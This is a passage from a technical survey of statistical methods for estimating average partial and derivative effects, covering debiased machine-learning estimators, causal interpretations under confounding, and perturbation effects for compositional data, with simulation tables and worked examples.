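To test the method, Klyne and Shah simulated outcomes from known functions, so that they could compute the true average effect. In five designs they generated 1,000 cases with the feature of interest and nine other, correlated features. The mean and spread of the feature of interest changed abruptly with the others. Its residual was normal in one design, a mixture of normals in two, and heavy-tailed in the other two, which the theory does not cover. A sixth design took its features from a real survey of 9,915 Americans and their retirement savings, where the location–scale model need not hold. They combined each design with three regression functions, one with a constant effect, one with a curved effect and one with an interaction, and repeated each of the 18 settings 1,000 times.

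All the methods that needed a flexible regression could use boosted trees. The competitors included a doubly robust formula that approximates the slope with a finite difference and estimates the score with quadratic functions, and a 2020 method by Rothenhäusler and Yu that uses quadratic functions throughout. Partially linear regression assumes that the feature of interest has the same effect everywhere. The table gives the coverage, the share of 95 per cent intervals that contained the true value. Its last column gives the estimated effect of income on net financial assets from a separate analysis of the real survey.

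| Method | Coverage in the simulations | Income effect in the survey (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Klyne and Shah | At least 87% in every setting, close to 95% in most | 0.46 (0.03) |
| Finite difference, quadratic score | As low as 78%, with visible bias in most settings | 0.39 (0.05) |
| Rothenhäusler and Yu | Good for a constant effect, very poor for some others | 0.27 (0.07) |
| Partially linear regression | Full for a constant effect, can drop to nothing otherwise | 0.86 (0.11) |
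| Ordinary least squares | Far below 95% in every setting | 0.93 (0.03) |

A coverage of 87 per cent means that the interval misses the true value 13 times in 100 instead of 5, so the method is good but not exact with 1,000 cases. In most settings, its misses fell about equally on both sides of the true value, which suggests that little bias remained. The finite-difference version often had slightly shorter intervals, but its misses fell mostly on one side. Partially linear regression was the best choice when its assumption of a constant effect held, but an analyst would have to know in advance that it did.

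On the survey data, every method shows that people with higher incomes have more assets, but the estimates range from 0.27 to 0.93, many standard errors apart. The two methods that assume a constant effect give by far the highest values, which Klyne and Shah take as a sign that the true relationship is curved. The true effect is unknown, and the standard errors don't include uncertainty about which method to trust.

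### Learning the correction weight directly

The correction multiplies each residual by minus the score. For other quantities the weight is different. For the average effect of switching a yes/no feature $T$, for example, it is $1/p(z)$ for cases with $T=1$ and $-1/(1-p(z))$ for the rest, where $p(z)$ is the probability that $T=1$ given the other features. Mathematicians call such a weight the Riesz representer of the quantity. It is the function $\alpha_0$ that satisfies, for every suitable function $g$,

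$$\mathbb{E}[g'(X,Z)] = \mathbb{E}[\alpha_0(X,Z)\,g(X,Z)],$$

with the relevant difference in place of $g'$ when the target is not a slope. For the average slope this is Stoker's identity, and $\alpha_0 = -s$.

Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues (2022), in *RieszNet and ForestRiesz*, learn $\alpha_0$ without first estimating a density. The goal is a function $\alpha$ with a small mean squared distance from $\alpha_0$. Expanding the square gives

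$$\mathbb{E}[(\alpha - \alpha_0)^2] = \mathbb{E}[\alpha^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha_0\,\alpha] + \mathbb{E}[\alpha_0^2].$$

The last term does not depend on $\alpha$. The middle one looks impossible to compute because it contains the unknown $\alpha_0$, but the definition of the representer with $g = \alpha$ turns it into $-2\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha']$. So minimising the distance is the same as minimising the Riesz loss,

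$$\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(X,Z)^2 - 2\,\alpha'(X,Z)\big],$$

and the sample average of this expression requires only the features. For a standard normal feature and candidates of the form $\alpha(x) = cx$, the loss is $c^2 - 2c$. It is smallest at $c = 1$, which gives $\alpha(x) = x$, exactly minus the score. No step divides by an estimated density or probability, and such divisions are a common cause of instability.

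RieszNet is a neural network that learns the weight and the regression together. Both tasks share its lower layers, which feed an output for $\alpha$ and further layers for $\hat f$. Training minimises the prediction error plus a multiple of the Riesz loss, plus a third term from targeted learning, a method that biostatisticians began developing in 2006. Targeted learning replaces $\hat f$ by $\hat f + \epsilon\hat\alpha$, with $\epsilon$ chosen by least squares, instead of adding a correction afterwards. The new residuals are uncorrelated with the weight, so the correction term is zero and the plug-in estimate equals the doubly robust one. In the running example, $\hat f = 0.9x$ and $\hat\alpha = x$, so $\epsilon$ is about 0.1 and the updated model has the correct slope. Balkus and colleagues extend this update to more complicated targets, such as the effects of treatments that change over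 time.

ForestRiesz is the version for random forests. Its trees may split on every feature except the one of interest, and within each leaf the weight $\alpha$ is a smooth function of that feature, such as a polynomial. This restriction is essential for slopes because if a tree could split on the feature itself and predict a constant in each leaf, $\alpha'$ would be zero almost everywhere. The Riesz loss would then reduce to the average of $\alpha^2$, which is smallest when $\alpha$ is zero, so the correction would vanish.

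Slopes also cause a problem for the theory, because the guarantee for this kind of learning requires any two weights that are close together to have similar slopes. Ripples violate this requirement, so the guarantee covers only families of functions that exclude them.

### The gasoline experiment

Chernozhukov and colleagues tested both methods by estimating how the price of gasoline affects how much households buy. They took real data on income, drivers, age and location for 3,640 households in the 2001 US National Household Travel Survey. They then drew new prices from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depended on those features, and generated consumption from a known formula. Price and consumption are both in logarithms, so the slope is the percentage change in consumption for a 1 per cent change in price. In the hardest design the slope varies with price and income and averages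 about $-0.6$. The table gives the results over 1,000 simulated datasets.

| Estimate | Bias | Root-mean-squared error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| RieszNet, slopes only | 0.053 | 0.562 | 5.6% |
| RieszNet, weights only | 0.061 | 0.496 | 91.6% |
| RieszNet, doubly robust | 0.062 | 0.504 | 87.7% |
| ForestRiesz, slopes only | 0.094 | 0.304 | 4.6% |
| ForestRiesz, weights only | −0.161 | 0.443 | 84.7% |
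| ForestRiesz, doubly robust | −0.131 | 0.377 | 90.9% |
| ForestRiesz, doubly robust with targeted update | −0.082 | 0.327 | 95.3% |
| Random forests, with the known formula for the weight | 0.055 | 0.327 | 91.2% |

The uncorrected averages of slopes were not especially biased, and for ForestRiesz they had the smallest error. But their confidence intervals were nearly useless because they didn't account for how much the fitted model would change with new data. In this experiment, the main benefit of the correction was valid confidence intervals. The estimates were noisy, with typical errors at least half the size of the true effect.

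The estimator in the last row uses the fact that price is normal given the other features, so its weight is $(x - m(z))/\sigma(z)^2$, with $m$ and $\sigma$ estimated by random forests. This estimator has the same error as the best learned weight and less bias, but its coverage is a little too low. The learned weights did about as well without using that fact. But the design follows a location–scale model exactly, so the results are weak evidence about features with more irregular distributions.

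Cross-fitting improved coverage but increased the error of one estimate. Without it, the coverage of the updated ForestRiesz estimate fell from 95.3 to 83.5 per cent, while its error stayed the same. The coverage of the plain doubly robust estimate fell only from 90.9 to 88.4 per cent, and its error fell from 0.377 to 0.293, probably because each forest could learn from all the data. These results support Chernozhukov and colleagues' recommendation to use cross-fitting for better confidence intervals.

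### Which features the weight should use

RieszNet's design rests on the argument that the shared layers should concentrate on whatever predicts the weight. Waagepetersen, Risom and colleagues argue the opposite in *Outcome-adapted Automatic Debiased Machine Learning* (2026). Leaving out a feature that predicts the feature of interest but has nothing to do with the outcome causes no bias, while including it makes the weights larger and the estimate noisier.

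In their simplest example, the probability of a yes/no treatment follows a logistic curve in a feature $W$ with steepness $\beta$, and $W$ does not affect the outcome. If the weight ignores $W$, the large-sample variance is $4/n$ for any $\beta$. If the weight includes $W$, the variance is $\big(2 + (e^\beta - e^{-\beta})/\beta\big)/n$, or about $8.7/n$ at $\beta = 3$. Dropping a feature can also help with slopes. In the earlier example of two normal features with a correlation of 0.95, dropping the second cuts the noise part of the variance to about a tenth if that feature does not affect the outcome.

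The general theorem concerns a summary of the features that keeps everything relevant to the mean and variance of the outcome. An estimate based on this summary has a variance no larger than that of an estimate based on all the features, and the reduction is greatest when the summary discards as much information about the weight as possible. For a broad class of targets, a summary that keeps the weight but discards information about the outcome can only raise the variance. Waagepetersen and colleagues therefore train a network to predict the outcome, freeze its lower layers, and then fit the weight on top of them. A penalty switches off units in the last shared layer to limit how much irrelevant information gets through.

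This also gives a new explanation of RieszNet's success. Its original settings put a weight of only 0.1 on the Riesz loss, so its shared layers may have learned mainly about the outcome. Waagepetersen and colleagues varied that weight on 1,000 simulated versions of a trial of home visits to premature infants. With a small weight, RieszNet performed like their own network. As the weight grew, its errors rose toward those of a network that learns the Riesz representer first.

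Their theory assumes that a small change in a function has a small effect on the target, so it does not cover derivatives. The experiment with a continuous feature therefore estimates the average effect of adding 1 to the feature instead of a derivative. Their network with the penalty had the lowest variance and squared error at every sample size. Coverage was too low for every method with 500 or 1,000 cases per stage, and close to 95 per cent with 1,500 or more.

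The summary may drop something that matters. Suppose the second of the two features with correlation 0.95 has a small effect, $f(x) = x_1 + 0.1x_2$, with noise of variance 1. Leaving it out raises the expected squared prediction error by about 0.1 per cent, which a network could easily miss. But the slope for $x_1$ then comes out at 1.095 instead of 1, because it includes most of the effect of $x_2$. The correction can't remove this bias, since its weights no longer contain $x_2$. With 1,000 cases, the bias of 0.095 is about as harmful as the extra noise from keeping $x_2$, which gives a standard error of 0.1. With 10,000 cases the standard error would be 0.03, so dropping the feature would be clearly worse.

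Waagepetersen and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals are valid for the true effect only if the information lost about the outcome shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, which they call a strong condition. When the condition is doubtful, they advise computing the interval by refitting everything on resampled data. The method therefore reduces noise but loses some of the doubly robust formula's protection, a tradeoff that looks best in small samples with strongly correlated features.

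### Leaving the estimate uncorrected

All of these corrections move the estimate from the fitted model's average partial effect towards that of the regression function. The plug-in estimate needs no correction when the goal is to study the fitted model itself, as it is for the auditor in the first section. If a bank scores applicants by income with the shrunken model $0.9x$, the auditor wants 0.9, and the corrected estimate of 1 would describe the borrowers instead of the bank's model.

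The auditor also needs no outcomes, score function or cross-fitting. For trees, a finite difference is better than smoothing, because smoothing would replace the bank's model with a slightly different one.

If the auditor does have outcomes, the correction term is useful on its own, because it estimates how far the model's average slope falls short of the real one, which is 0.1 in this example. A value well above zero would suggest that the bank's model understates how much income matters for repayment, even though its predictions pass every accuracy test.

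## Which average to take and when it is a causal effect, from 2019

The corrections in the previous section move an estimate towards the average slope of the regression function, but they do not show whether that slope is also the effect of changing the feature.

Suppose an analysis of exam scores gives an average partial effect of 2 points per hour of weekly tutoring. This could mean that a fitted model's prediction rises by 2 points when its tutoring input increases by an hour. It could mean that pupils with an extra hour score 2 points more, on average, than similar pupils without it. Or it could mean that an extra hour would raise a pupil's score by 2 points. Only the last is a causal effect, and a hidden common cause of tutoring and scores can make the three numbers differ.

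For example, let $H$ be parental support, which is unrecorded and standard normal. Hours of tutoring, measured from their average, are $X = H + e$, where $e$ is standard normal and independent of $H$. The score is $Y = X + 2H$ plus noise, so an extra hour adds 1 point. But pupils with an extra hour also have half a unit more support on average, which adds another point, so the regression function is $f(x) = 2x$. A model that shrinks its predictions by a tenth returns $1.8x$. The model's prediction changes by 1.8 points per hour, the average scores of pupils an hour apart differ by 2, and the causal effect is 1. The doubly robust correction moves the estimate from 1.8 to 2, which is further from the causal effect, and more data would not help.

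### Shifting everyone slightly

Rothenhäusler and Yu (2019), in *Incremental Causal Effects*, define the causal version of the average partial effect. Let $Y(x)$ be the outcome a person would have if their feature were $x$. The incremental effect is the change in the average outcome, per unit, when everyone's feature moves slightly from its current value:

$$\theta = \lim_{\delta \to 0} \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y(X+\delta) - Y(X)]}{\delta}.$$

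A small tax rise for everyone is a change of this kind. The more common average treatment effect, $\mathbb{E}[Y(x')] - \mathbb{E}[Y(x)]$, instead compares the average outcome if everyone had the value $x'$ with the average outcome if everyone had $x$.

To estimate an average treatment effect from observational data, researchers usually assume ignorability and overlap. Ignorability means that, among people with the same recorded features $Z$, the value of $X$ is unrelated to the outcomes they would have at each level of $X$. Overlap means that people with any given $Z$ could have any value of $X$. Overlap often fails. For example, doctors do not give very low doses to patients with severe symptoms, so there are no data on how those patients would respond to such doses.

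A slight shift needs much weaker assumptions. Local overlap requires only that the density of $X$ given the other features is continuous. For example, if some patients with severe symptoms take 40 mg, others like them take 39 or 41. Local ignorability allows a hidden feature $H$ as long as, near each observed point, either $H$ does not affect who gets which value of $X$ or it does not affect the average outcome.

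Rothenhäusler and Yu give an example in which ignorability fails overall but holds locally. $X$ has the same sign as a hidden trait $H$, but among people with the same sign, the size of $X$ is unrelated to $H$. The outcome is $2x$ up to $x = 1$ and $2x + (x-1)H$ beyond it. Ignorability holds locally because the trait does not affect the outcome below 1, and the mix of traits is the same at every $x$ above 0. With a standard normal trait and half-normal sizes, the average slope of the regression function is 2.13, which equals the incremental effect. But the average outcome is 4.8 higher for people at $x=2$ than for people at $x=0$, while moving everyone from 0 to 2 would raise it by only 4. The people observed at 2 all have positive traits, so on average they respond more strongly than the whole population would.

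In the tutoring example neither condition holds, since parental support affects both tutoring and scores everywhere. Rothenhäusler and Yu bound the resulting bias. If $\theta_{\text{reg}}$ is the average slope of the regression function without $H$, then

$$|\theta - \theta_{\text{reg}}| \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X,Z] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X,Z,H]\big| \cdot \big|s(X \mid Z) - s(X \mid Z,H)\big|\Big],$$

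where $s$ is the score function, with and without $H$ among the other features. A person contributes nothing if either factor is zero, so strong confounding in a small part of the population does limited damage. In the tutoring example the bound is 1, which is exactly the bias.

Their assumptions also rule out interference, where one person's feature affects another person's outcome. The no-interference assumption is doubtful in one of their own examples, the effect of slightly higher pay on ride-hailing drivers' availability, because drivers compete for the same passengers.

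### Precision compared with a large change

A slight shift can also be easier to estimate. Suppose that $X$ given the other features is normal with constant variance, that the outcome noise is constant, and that the researcher fits a least-squares regression flexible enough to contain both $f$ and the score. Rothenhäusler and Yu prove that, in large samples, the squared error of the average slope is then no larger than that of the per-unit difference between any two fixed levels. (They measure both errors against the true averages for the observed sample.)

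The table gives root-mean-squared errors from their simulations for estimates of the effect of moving everyone from $-0.5$ to $0.5$. In the genome design, they instead drew the two levels at random from the data.

| Design | Cases | Average slope | Difference between two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal features | 50 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Heavy-tailed features | 50 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Features from a fruit-fly genome study, simulated outcome | 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
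| Noise that grows with the size of $x$ | 50 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The average slope was more precise in the first three designs, although heavy-tailed features violate the theorem's assumptions. It was less precise in the last design, where $x$ ran from $-0.5$ to 1.5 and the noise was largest at the upper end. The average slope uses those noisy observations, while the levels $-0.5$ and $0.5$ lie where there is less noise. Rothenhäusler and Yu suggest restricting such analyses to a less noisy subgroup, but the answer then describes a different population.

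### Weights that need no density

Even when the average slope is a causal effect, estimating it without bias still requires the score of one feature given all the others. Powell, Stock and Stoker weighted the slopes by the density to avoid dividing by it. *Parameterising the effect of a continuous treatment using average derivative effects* (Hines, Diaz-Ordaz and Vansteelandt, 2026) looks for weights that make a density estimate unnecessary.

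Their starting point is a function $\alpha(x,z)$ that multiplies the outcomes. They show that if $\alpha$ averages to zero among people with the same $z$, and $\mathbb{E}[\alpha X] = 1$, then $\mathbb{E}[\alpha Y]$ is a weighted average of the slopes of $f$, with weights that average to 1. The researcher can therefore choose a convenient $\alpha$ and work out afterwards which slopes it favours. Two choices lead to

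$$\psi = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y \mid Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(X \mid Z)}\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Psi = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y \mid Z)]}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid Z)]}.$$

The ratio inside $\psi$ is the slope of a straight line fitted to people with the same $z$. The equal-weighted slope $\psi$ averages these slopes over the population, while the variance-weighted slope $\Psi$ gives more weight to groups in which the feature varies more. Both require only averages, variances and covariances, not the density of $X$.

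Suppose half the population has a slope of 1 and a feature variance of 1, and the other half has a slope of 3 and a variance of 9. The equal-weighted slope is 2, but the variance-weighted slope is $(1 + 27)/10 = 2.8$. The variance-weighted estimate is more precise, because outcome noise with variance 1 adds $0.2/n$ to its variance and $0.56/n$ to that of the equal-weighted estimate.

The lines also weight people within each group. If the feature is normal given the others, every slope counts equally and $\psi$ is the ordinary average partial effect. For the skewed density $\tfrac12x^2e^{-x}$ from the section on the 1980s, the weight at $x$ is $x/3$, so a person at 6 counts six times as much as a person at 1. This is why least squares gave 8 for $f(x)=x^2$ when the average slope was 6. For a feature uniform on $[0,1]$, the weight is $6x(1-x)$, which is 1.5 in the middle and zero at the ends.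 The weights in both averages are never negative, so if every slope is positive, the average is too.

$\Psi$ has the smallest variance from outcome noise of all the averages in this class if that noise has constant variance. This also explains Rothenhäusler and Yu's result, because when the feature is normal with constant variance, $\Psi$ is the plain average slope, and the per-unit difference between two levels that their regression estimates is another average in the class.

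To estimate $\Psi$, the researcher predicts the outcome and the feature of interest from the other features, then regresses the outcome's residuals on the feature's residuals. This is the partially linear regression from the previous section, whose intervals sometimes missed the true average slope in every simulation. The regression does correctly estimate $\Psi$, which is a different average.

### The warfarin analysis

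Hines and colleagues applied both averages to 1,732 patients on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The feature is the weekly dose, and the outcome is the international normalised ratio (INR), which is higher when blood takes longer to clot. They adjusted for 13 other patient characteristics, including genetic ones. The table gives the cross-fitted estimates in thousandths of an INR unit per milligram of weekly dose.

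| Average | Estimate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Variance-weighted | 1.9 | 0.7 to 3.1 |
| Equal-weighted, with a regression for the reciprocal of the variance | 1.3 | −0.5 to 3.2 |
| Equal-weighted, with the variance found by subtraction | 91 | −155 to 337 |

On the first estimate, an extra 10 mg a week raises the INR by about 0.02. The equal-weighted estimate is similar but less precise, and its interval includes zero. The last row shows that $\psi$ can be unstable. That estimate divides by the dose variance, calculated as the estimated mean of the squared dose minus the square of the estimated mean dose, and this difference can be close to zero or negative. Learning the reciprocal of the variance directly avoids this problem.

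Under the location–scale model of Klyne and Shah, the implied weights were mostly close to 1, so both averages roughly describe the whole group of patients. The case for a causal interpretation is weaker, because doctors adjust warfarin doses to bring each patient's INR into a target range, so patients who are sensitive to the drug end up on low doses with an ordinary INR. Unless the 13 characteristics capture that sensitivity, the estimates probably understate the effect of a higher dose.

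### Starting from the outcome weights

Yu (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Optimal Continuous Treatment Effects*, takes over the idea of choosing $\alpha$ first and shows that it works under weaker conditions. (This is Fangzhou Yu, an economist in Sydney, not the co-author of the incremental effect.) The central quantity is a cumulative weight,

$$W(x,z) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(X,Z)\,\mathbf{1}\{X \le x\} \mid Z = z\big],$$

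where $\mathbf{1}\{X \le x\}$ is 1 for people at or below $x$ and 0 for the rest. The weighted average slope is the integral of the slopes times $W$, averaged over $Z$. Because $\alpha$ averages to zero, $W$ is zero at both ends of the feature's range, and the boundary terms of Stoker's integration by parts vanish even if the density stops abruptly. For a uniform feature and $f(x)=x$, Stoker's identity gave 0 instead of 1, whereas the variance-weighted slope is 1.

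The feature may also pile up at one value, such as zero investment, or have gaps where no one is observed. $W$ is constant across a gap, so only the difference in average outcome between the gap's two edges matters. Ignorability can also be weakened to require only that the average outcomes are unconfounded. People may then choose their level according to how variable their outcome would be, as when cautious firms invest less.

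Yu also estimates an average that Hines and colleagues derived but did not recommend, because its population is hard to describe. It gives more weight where outcomes are less noisy, and has the smallest variance when outcome noise differs between people or levels. The gain in precision was modest in simulations with 5,000 cases. When the noise differed between people, a version that gives more weight to people with less noisy outcomes had a standard error of 0.065, compared with 0.074 for the variance-weighted slope. But its target was 0.80, while the plain average slope was 1.00. The reweighting reduced the standard error by 12 per cent but moved the target by three standard errors.

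Yu's application shows how much the population being averaged over can shift. The data cover 237 winners of a Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s, and the effect is the change in yearly earnings per dollar of yearly prize.

| Average | Effect (standard error) | Men | Mean age | Mean earnings before the win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average slope from an estimated density | −0.065 (0.131) | 58% | 47 | $12,800 |
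| Equal-weighted | −0.044 (0.025) | 58% | 47 | $12,800 |
| Variance-weighted | −0.024 (0.011) | 74% | 52 | $11,300 |
| Also weighted by noise between people | −0.001 (0.002) | 60% | 60 | $3,900 |
| Also weighted by noise between people and prizes | −0.004 (0.003) | 63% | 59 | $4,100 |

The last two estimates are very precise and close to zero, but they mainly describe people around 60 who earned little before they won. Their earnings are easy to predict partly because they are low, and people who earn little can't reduce their earnings by much. The variance-weighted slope, which Yu prefers here, is the only estimate that differs clearly from zero, but a tenth of the sample, about 24 people, gets two thirds of the weight.

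Hines and colleagues concede that critics may call such weighting "moving the goalposts", but defend it for small or noisy samples and for samples that do not represent a clear population. Their defence is convincing for testing whether a feature has any effect, because every weighted average is zero if the feature affects no one. It is much weaker for forecasting a change that applies to everyone, which requires the plain average slope. A precise estimate of another average can mislead more than an imprecise estimate of the right one. Yu recommends reporting the make-up of the weighted population, which at least lets readers see how it differs from the full population.

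### When a common cause is missing

No choice of weights removes the effect of an unrecorded common cause. In *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect*, Zhang (2025) calculates how strong such a cause would have to be to overturn a result.

The strength is a number $\gamma$. Take two people with the same recorded features and consider the odds of one level of $X$ rather than another. Knowing the hidden cause may multiply or divide these odds by at most $e^{\gamma d}$, where $d$ is the distance between the levels. It follows that the hidden cause changes the score by at most $\gamma$. By Stoker's identity the effect is minus the average of outcome times score, and the changes in the score average to zero among people with the same $X$ and $Z$. The worst case therefore adds $\gamma$ to the score for people with outcomes below the median of their group and subtracts it for those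 above, or the reverse. The effect must lie within

$$\theta_{\text{reg}} \pm \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,|Y - M(X,Z)|,$$

where $M$ is the median outcome given $X$ and $Z$. For a yes/no outcome with probability $p$, the average of the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$ replaces the average distance from the median.

The application uses 5,219 Americans who were aged 12 to 17 when a national survey began in 1997. The feature is the logarithm of household income, and the outcome is whether the child had enrolled in college by 21. Adjusting for race, gender, parents' education and wealth, Zhang estimates an effect of 0.108, with an interval from 0.075 to 0.141, so 10 per cent more income is associated with about 1 percentage point more enrolment. The lower bound on the effect reaches zero at $\gamma = 0.32$, and the confidence limit for that bound reaches zero at 0.22. At 0.32, the hidden cause changes the odds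 of a doubled income by a quarter. Innate ability or location, which Zhang names as possible confounders, could plausibly do that. But the method places no limit on the hidden cause's link with the outcome, so the worst case also requires the hidden cause to separate those who enrol from those who don't.

A second application concerns petrol consumption in 5,001 Canadian households. Two estimation methods put the price elasticity at −0.28 and −0.16, and the bounds reach zero at $\gamma = 0.92$ and 0.53. The petrol result may well be more fragile than the income result, although its values of $\gamma$ look safer, because $\gamma$ is measured per unit of the feature. A one-unit difference in log price means petrol at 2.7 times the price, which few households in one country would ever face. For a 10 per cent difference in price, a $\gamma$ of 0.92 changes the odds by only 9 per cent.

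In simulations with a normal feature and a continuous outcome, intervals that ignored the hidden cause contained the true effect in 2 to 24 per cent of samples. With $\gamma$ at 0.35, the low end of the range containing the true strength, coverage was at least 97 per cent in every setting. The bounds seem cautious, and Zhang does not know whether tighter ones exist. They also require the hidden cause's strength to be limited. In the tutoring example, support is normally distributed and so can be arbitrarily extreme, which means no finite $\gamma$ is large enough.

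### Effects at each level

Positive and negative slopes cancel in a causal average just as they do in a descriptive one. *Doubly Robust Inference on Causal Derivative Effects for Continuous Treatments* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) gives an example in which the average outcome rises and then falls symmetrically around a treatment level of 3.5. The average slope is zero, even though more treatment helps below 3.5 and harms above it.

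They therefore estimate the slope of the average outcome $\mathbb{E}[Y(x)]$ at each level, which they call the derivative effect curve. If the recorded features include every common cause of the treatment and the outcome, $\mathbb{E}[Y(x)]$ is the partial dependence curve of the regression function, so a partial dependence plot of that function can be read causally. The derivative effect curve requires stronger assumptions than a single average, because it describes moving the whole population to one level. Overlap must hold everywhere, or the researcher must assume that the effects of the treatment and of the other features are additive. The estimate's error also falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, like that of any slope estimated at a single point.

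The derivative effect curve can also hide effects. In the earlier example $f(x,z) = x^2z$, with correlated features, the average slope is 1.6, but the partial dependence is flat, so the curve is zero at every level. Zhang and Chen equate the mean of their curve with the average derivative effect under regularity conditions, but the two differ in this example even though it is smooth. Hines and colleagues list them as two different weighted averages.

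### Inputs that cause one another

All the effects so far hold the other features fixed. If the feature of interest causes some of them, changing it in reality would change them too. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) includes these indirect changes when describing a fitted model.

In their example, parental income $P$ is uniform between 0 and 1.5, school funding is $F = 2P^3$ plus noise, and a graduate's salary is $F - P^2$ plus noise. With funding held fixed, higher parental income lowers the salary by 1.5 per unit on average. But higher parental income also raises funding, so its total effect on salary averages $+3$ per unit.

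Drawing the total curve for a fitted model requires a causal model of the inputs, but not of the outcome. Suppose one case is a school with $P = 1$ and $F = 2.1$. The causal model predicts funding of 2, so the school has 0.1 more than expected. The user raises $P$ to 1.1, recalculates funding as 2.76, including the extra 0.1, and queries the fitted model at the new pair. If the fitted model is exactly $F - P^2$, the prediction rises from 1.10 to 1.55. With funding left at 2.1, it would fall to 0.89. Repeating the funding adjustment and query for every case and every value of $P$ gives one curve per case, and the mean of these curves is the total dependence curve.

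Loftus and colleagues prove that an ordinary partial dependence plot shows an input's direct effect on the prediction, with every other input kept at its original value. The plot therefore has a causal meaning, but only for the model's output. A random forest trained on the example data showed a rising direct dependence on parental income, although the true direct effect is negative. Funding and income are so closely linked in these data that the forest probably could not separate their effects. Even a linear model had a curved total dependence on income, because funding is a nonlinear function of income.

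For an auditor, the direct curve describes how the prediction changes if someone edits one entry on a form, and the total curve how it changes if a person's circumstances change. The total curve is only as reliable as the causal model of the inputs, which comes from assumptions or from the same observational data. Loftus and colleagues also point out that the direct curve has no meaning for some inputs, such as a country's population, GDP and GDP per head. No one can change one and hold the other two fixed, because any two determine the third.

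## Perturbing features that must sum to one, from 2023

In Loftus and colleagues' example, population, GDP and GDP per head cannot be changed separately. Shares of a whole are a more common case of the same problem. If a larger proportion of a school's pupils are Asian, a smaller proportion must belong to some other group. Statisticians have dealt with this by widening the definition of a partial effect from changing one feature to moving the whole input along a path.

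### Paths instead of single features

A perturbation gives every input $x$ its own path $\psi(x,\gamma)$, which starts at $x$ when $\gamma = 0$ and moves away as $\gamma$ grows. Its average effect is the average rate at which the function begins to change along these paths:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial\gamma} f\big(\psi(X,\gamma)\big)\Big|_{\gamma=0}\right].$$

If the features are free to move separately, the chain rule turns this into

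$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_k \omega_k(X)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}(X)\right],$$

where $\omega_k(x)$ is the initial speed of feature $k$ on the path from $x$. If feature $j$ moves at speed 1 and the others stay still, $\tau$ is the ordinary average partial effect. If several features move at fixed speeds, it is the small-step limit of a forward difference in several features, per unit of $\gamma$.

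Economists have a parallel result for policies that governments introduce gradually. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Structural Representations and Identification of Marginal Policy Effects*, consider a policy that changes a variable $D$ into $\pi_t(D)$, where $\pi_0(D) = D$. The outcome is $Y = m(D, X, \varepsilon)$, with recorded features $X$ and unrecorded influences $\varepsilon$. The mean outcome then starts to change at the rate

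$$\mathbb{E}\big[\dot\pi(D)\;\partial_d\, m(D,X,\varepsilon)\big],$$

where $\dot\pi(D)$ is the initial speed of the policy for someone at $D$. A shift of everyone by the same amount, $D + t$, has $\dot\pi = 1$ and gives the average slope.

Suppose half of a school's pupils have one hour of tutoring a week and the other half have three. An extra hour would add 4 points to the score of a pupil with one hour and 2 points to that of a pupil with three. A small equal increase for everyone raises the mean score by 3 points per hour. An equal percentage increase has speed $D$, so its rate is $(1\times4 + 3\times2)/2 = 5$, and 1 per cent more tutoring adds 0.05 points. Moving hours from pupils with one hour to pupils with three keeps the mean hours constant and has a rate of $(-4+2)/2 = -1$. The slopes are the same under all three policies, so the rates differ only because the paths do.

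Wang and colleagues derive similar formulas for other properties of the outcome distribution. For the median, the average covers only people whose outcome is at the median. The formulas follow from the definitions alone, but estimating them from observational data requires a further assumption, such as that $D$ is unrelated to $\varepsilon$ among people with the same $X$. Stoker's integration by parts still applies, but with a single feature the weight on each outcome is $-\big[\dot\pi(D)\,s(D) + \dot\pi'(D)\big]$ instead of $-s(D)$, because the speed now varies from person to person.

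### Why a share cannot move alone

A composition is a list of shares that add up to one, such as a school's racial make-up. Gut bacteria data are another example, because sequencing machines read a limited number of DNA fragments and so measure relative abundance, not absolute numbers. Ailer, Müller and Kilbertus (2025) point out in *Instrumental variable estimation for compositional treatments* that a species' share can rise while its numbers fall, if the other species decline faster.

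Adding 0.01 to only the first share of the composition $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ raises the total to 1.01, so the result is no longer a composition. A fitted model still returns a prediction there, but only by extrapolating. For example, the models $z_1$ and $1 - z_2 - z_3$ give the same prediction for every composition, but their derivatives with respect to $z_1$ are 1 and 0. Huang, Ailer and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised Learning and Model Analysis with Compositional Data*, warn that average derivatives and partial dependence plots both evaluate a model at points that are not compositions.

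The regression function has the same problem, but worse. The other shares determine the first one exactly, so cases with the same other shares always have the same first share, and more data would not help. In a linear regression, adding the same constant to every share's coefficient and subtracting it from the intercept leaves all predictions unchanged. *Learning Collapsed Patterns in Compositional Data* (2026) therefore replaces the effect of one part with the effect of shifting mass from one part to another, which is the difference between their coefficients. Shifting mass from the second part to the first has an effect of 1 in both models above.

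### Jumps and gradual changes

Lundborg and Pfister began the work in *Perturbation-based Effect Measures for Compositional Data* in 2023, and its August 2026 version asks the researcher to specify how a perturbation changes every part of the composition. They distinguish binary perturbations, which jump to an endpoint, from directional perturbations, which start to move along a path.

Removing the first part and rescaling the rest is a binary perturbation. It turns $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ into $(0, 0.6, 0.4)$. If $Z$ is the composition and $\psi(Z,1)$ the endpoint, the average effect is

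$$\lambda = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(\psi(Z,1))\big] - \mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{P}\big(\psi(Z,1)\ne Z\big)}.$$

The denominator is the proportion of cases that the perturbation changes. Dividing by it makes $\lambda$ the average change among cases that originally had the part.

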